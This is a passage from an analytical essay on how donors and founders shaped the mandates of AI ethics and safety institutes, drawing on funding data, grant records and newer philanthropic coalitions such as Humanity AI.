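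In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure how widely industry funds academics. They searched the published CVs of computer science professors at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto for links to 14 technology companies. Their table leaves out professors whose funding they couldn't establish.

| Professors | Direct funding from a company | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
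|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

They also found 17 position papers on AI's effects on society in the journals Nature and Science. Ten had at least one author with a financial tie to one of the companies.

Abdalla and Abdalla use a comparison with the tobacco industry to explain how technology companies' funding could influence research even if every researcher is honest. Cigarette companies set up a research council that paid for a lot of good science. But the people in charge of its grants, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and preferred studies of the basic biology of cancer. A scientist could do excellent work with that money without ever studying cigarettes. Abdalla and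 Abdalla think researchers will adapt their plans to a funder's views without being asked, though they don't claim that technology companies intend anything similar to what the cigarette companies did.

The figures can't confirm this, though it is plausible. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct company funding than other AI professors, so the companies may have been funding AI research in general. Only one of the 33 had no tie at all, so there is almost nobody to compare the others with. The study also counted only companies, whereas most of the known donors to the five bodies were foundations and rich individuals.

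Neither work explains why some bodies included catastrophic risk and others did not. Ochigame's complaint was about remedies, and researchers who adjust court software and those who campaign to ban it are both working on present harms.

Technology money also went to people who worried about extinction. According to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, MIRI's lead donor, the investor Peter Thiel, was the first investor in DeepMind. If the same industry paid for both kinds of work, we can't tell which kind an organization would do from where its money came from.

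### One donor with several aims

Reid Hoffman's giving is the best test of whether donors set the scope, because he funded several bodies at about the same time. By January 2017 he was backing both the Fund and OpenAI, according to *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches*, and he later supported Stanford's HAI. The Fund mostly paid for studies of existing software, HAI developed new AI, and OpenAI set out to build machines that could outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If Hoffman's wishes had set the scope, the three should have been more alike.

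If he was diversifying, as investors do, and wanted something different from each gift, then any combination of gifts would fit the theory. His stated reasons don't help much either. When the Fund launched, he told GeekWire that there was "an urgency to ensure that AI benefits society and minimizes harm", which could explain his giving to all three.

The Fund's record also counts against Ochigame's version of the theory. Technology investors provided most of its money, yet it supported the campaign for local bans on face surveillance, the kind of rule he says the industry opposes. It also paid for work on pretrial software. Etulain and colleagues report that Massachusetts changed a bill after the Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center urged legislators to investigate such software more thoroughly. AI Now took company money and still criticised Google, though its later ban on corporate money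 suggests that its leaders saw a real risk of influence.

Some of the evidence in Ochigame's own account suggests that donors did not set the scope. He and his colleagues thought Ito was free to leave the Partnership because the Knight Foundation, which is not a technology company's charity, was one of the Fund's main supporters. If they were right, Ito stayed by choice. The account also includes an example of an academic influencing a donor. Ito told Ochigame that he informally advised Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, on which AI ethicists Schmidt's foundation should support.

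The Leverhulme Centre used the Leverhulme Trust's money for its long-term work and a grant from the Fund for its interpretability work. A small project grant can therefore determine what a few researchers do for two or three years without changing the institute's purpose.

Donors seem to have had the most influence when they already had a settled view of the problem. After paying for AI Now's civil rights post, for example, the Ford Foundation supported Timnit Gebru's institute for research on AI's harms to marginalised groups, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Ford was an unlikely first choice for anyone seeking money to study superintelligence. The Leverhulme Trust had no such settled view, so its applicants could propose what they liked. Schwarzman was somewhere in between. He proposed the ethics of AI as the subject and worried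 about jobs, and Oxford's philosophers then wrote about rights, democracy and judges.

How donors made their fortunes is a poorer guide to an institute's or fund's scope. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that technology billionaires tended to support projects that emphasise AI's benefits, while foundations without technology money tended to focus on its dangers. But it also named Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who both gave money to groups that warn about extinction.

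### What the founders had worked on before

The founders' earlier work predicts the mandates better than their donors do.

| Body | Who shaped the plan | Their earlier work | Who proposed the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre | Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh | Threats to human survival, at CSER | The applicants |
| AI Now | Crawford, Whittaker | Bias in software that sorts people; research at Microsoft and Google | The founders, with White House officials |
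| The Fund | Ito, Zittrain and the main donors | The internet and society; driverless cars | Donors and academics together |
| HAI | Li, Etchemendy | AI research; running a university | Li |
| Oxford Institute | The university's philosophers, later Tasioulas | Ethics, law and human rights | Schwarzman |

The Fund's first areas followed its anchor institutions' research especially closely. Autonomous vehicles became one of the first three areas, and the Media Lab's Moral Machine had collected 2.5 million responses by the time the Fund launched, according to the Knight Foundation.

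Jonathan Zittrain's work continued in much the same way. In October 2016 he and Jack Balkin, a law professor, proposed in the Atlantic that internet companies should owe their users a duty of loyalty. The Berkman Klein Center developed the idea with the Fund's support, and it influenced a bill in the US Senate. Etulain and colleagues list the Atlantic essay among the work that came out of the Fund, although it appeared three months before the Fund launched.

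The donors appear to have chosen people before they had a detailed programme. They announced the Fund on 10 January 2017, and the earliest proposal the evaluators cite from the two anchors is dated 12 April, though there may have been earlier drafts.

Stuart Russell's funding also supports this explanation, because his main concern stayed the same across different donors. By August 2016 he had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. That month he also obtained a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn 2016) described the center's subject as value alignment, a problem Russell had been warning about before any of the five bodies opened.

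But donors can also set the scope through their choice of founder. Open Philanthropy had made the risks of advanced AI a priority earlier that year, before it began concrete discussions with Russell about a new centre. It explained that he seemed more focused on those risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. A donor who chooses a founder on that basis doesn't need to attach conditions to the money.

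At Cambridge and Stanford, the founders had a plan before they looked for money, so they were mostly responsible for the scope. At Oxford, the donor started with the broad subject, and Tasioulas became director more than a year after the university had announced its list of topics. At the Fund, the main donors were also founders, so it is unclear whether the scope was set by donors or founding staff.

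Leaders' earlier work also can't explain changes in an institute's scope while they remain in charge. Li and Etchemendy were still running HAI in 2021, when it published its chapter on catastrophes from future models, and the technology had changed far more by then than their backgrounds had.

### Whether the bodies left catastrophe to specialists

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) were already funding research on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy contributed to the institute's first grant round because there were more good proposals than the available money could cover, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave more money to MIRI and chose eight doctoral students from more than 175 applicants for fellowships. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible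 AI (2019)* describes a small additional grant to the Berkeley centre that year.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, over five years | $5,555,550 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
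| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI, over two years | $2,652,500 |
| May 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Doctoral fellowships, over five years | About $2,325,000 |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, over two years | $200,000 |

The list is incomplete, since MIRI also received a three-year grant in October 2017. Open Philanthropy's six grants in the table add up to about $41.9 million. Without OpenAI, which was building AI as well as studying its safety, the total is $11.9 million, about half of what the Fund gave away.

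These donors did think about how to divide the work. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, explained that he looked for causes that were important, neglected and possible to make progress on. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and he considered the risk of a catastrophe from such AI "highly neglected". He was less inclined to work on job losses because they would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract somewhat more attention from others.

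So a specialist donor left some harms to others partly because others were working on them. The founders of the five bodies never said that they left catastrophic risk to specialists for the same reason. The Fund's founders also left every specialist in catastrophic risk off their list of initiatives they admired, which would be odd if they were relying on those specialists.

The dates don't fit well either. AI Now's scope was already near-term when the White House announced its workshops in May 2016, three months before the Berkeley grant. The Leverhulme Centre included long-term risk even though CSER and Bostrom's institute already studied it. Nor did the subject have plenty of money in 2016. In August, Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor who might soon give the Berkeley centre substantial support. Russell's research set that centre's scope, but its existence depended on a donor because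 he wouldn't have announced it without such support.

Of the founders, Crawford comes closest to confirming the theory. She worked on problems she thought funders of superintelligence research were neglecting. This did divide the work between her and the specialists, but she chose her subject because she objected to their priorities. In 2016 she and Karnofsky each thought the other's subject was getting more attention than their own.

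The theory works better for later years, when the specialists had far more money. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million for work on AI risk by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff, and more than $450 million by 2025, according to its own *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Its renewal for the Berkeley centre was worth almost $12 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Per year, that was about sixteen times what Russell had been getting from the Leverhulme Trust. By then a university that left out AI risk could reasonably assume that someone else would fund it.

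### Humanity AI and the newer donors

In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme worth more than twenty times what the Fund gave away. The MacArthur Foundation described the members as supporters of the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. MacArthur co-chairs the coalition with one of the Fund's original donors, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Ford, an early donor to AI Now, is also a member.

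The coalition has mostly repeated the old division so far. AI Now was among the first recipients, with a grant of $500,000, according to Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M*. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million, for community-led projects on education, on labour and the economy, and on the humanities, arts and culture. These themes would easily cover a teachers' union worried about marking software, but not engineers who wanted to test whether a model resists correction.

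*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* describes how Coefficient Giving limits its governance work to AI that could transform the world, and especially to catastrophic risks from it. *Navigating Transformative AI* reports that the funder has made more than 570 grants on AI.

This doesn't prove that the two groups of donors coordinate, because foundations that have supported schools and artists for decades would probably choose them anyway. The term "security" also leaves Humanity AI room to fund work on weapons or dangerous models later, so its record is better read as not addressing catastrophic risk than as rejecting it.

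Some newer groups cross the division. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its founders include Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty. The coalition aims to shape policy and markets, however, so its members can agree on a law without agreeing on how to spend a grant. Stix and Maas recommended roughly this kind of cooperation in 2021.

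The OpenAI Foundation spends its own money on both AI risk and community needs. One programme supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks. Another gave $50 million to 163 American non-profits in October 2026 for purposes such as local journalism and help with housing, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Recipients can use any company's AI, or none.

Donors of this kind may soon have much more to give than those of 2016. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund* (2026). Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities. Independent safety research may come to depend on the same listings. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*,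 reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan also reports that the next wave of such funding depends on the companies listing.

Ochigame's worry applies more directly to these donors than it did to Hoffman. If a fund's wealth consists of an AI company's shares, a researcher who shows that the company's product is unsafe could cause the fund to lose money. This would be as awkward for someone studying catastrophic risk as for someone studying hiring software. AI Now's rule against corporate money would also need an addition to cover such a fund, because a charity that owns a company's shares is not quite a company.

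### What grant agreements and minutes could show

Published sources mostly record what donors agreed to and what founders were willing to announce, and seldom what either side asked for and gave up. A plan from which catastrophic risk was cut during negotiation would look the same to outsiders as one that never included it.

The Fund's papers would be the easiest place to start, because the evaluators have already read many of them. Besides the April 2017 proposal, Etulain and colleagues cite a memo to the Fund's principals from 1 June that year and the Berkman Klein Center's first grant agreement, from 18 September. A reader who read the three in date order could see whether anything about advanced AI had been dropped. The board's minutes might then show whether a donor or an academic had removed it.

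Rejected proposals would be even more useful. If the Fund turned down several good applications on long-term risk, its leaders chose the near term deliberately. If it never received any, the near-term focus more likely arose because they found most grants through people they knew. The same test would work at Cambridge, where the bids that lost to the Leverhulme Centre would show what else the university might have chosen.

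The important document for Oxford is Schwarzman's gift agreement, along with the drafts the university sent him before it. For HAI it would be letters sent to donors before March 2019, and for AI Now the first proposal to Ford, which should show who suggested a post on civil rights. The universities could publish these documents voluntarily, with private details removed, whereas the tobacco companies' files became public only because of lawsuits.

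Even complete files would omit conversations, such as those between Schwarzman and Oxford's vice-chancellor. They would also omit the influence that Abdalla and Abdalla think matters most, which occurs when applicants guess what a donor wants and never write the proposal they would otherwise have sent. The best way to detect this influence is to compare what one researcher sent to several donors. By the end of 2016, Russell had money from four: the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute, the military and Open Philanthropy. If he described much the same research to all of them, they had little effect on his plans. If he raised the risk of catastrophe only with donors who already feared it, those donors had more influence than their grant terms suggest.
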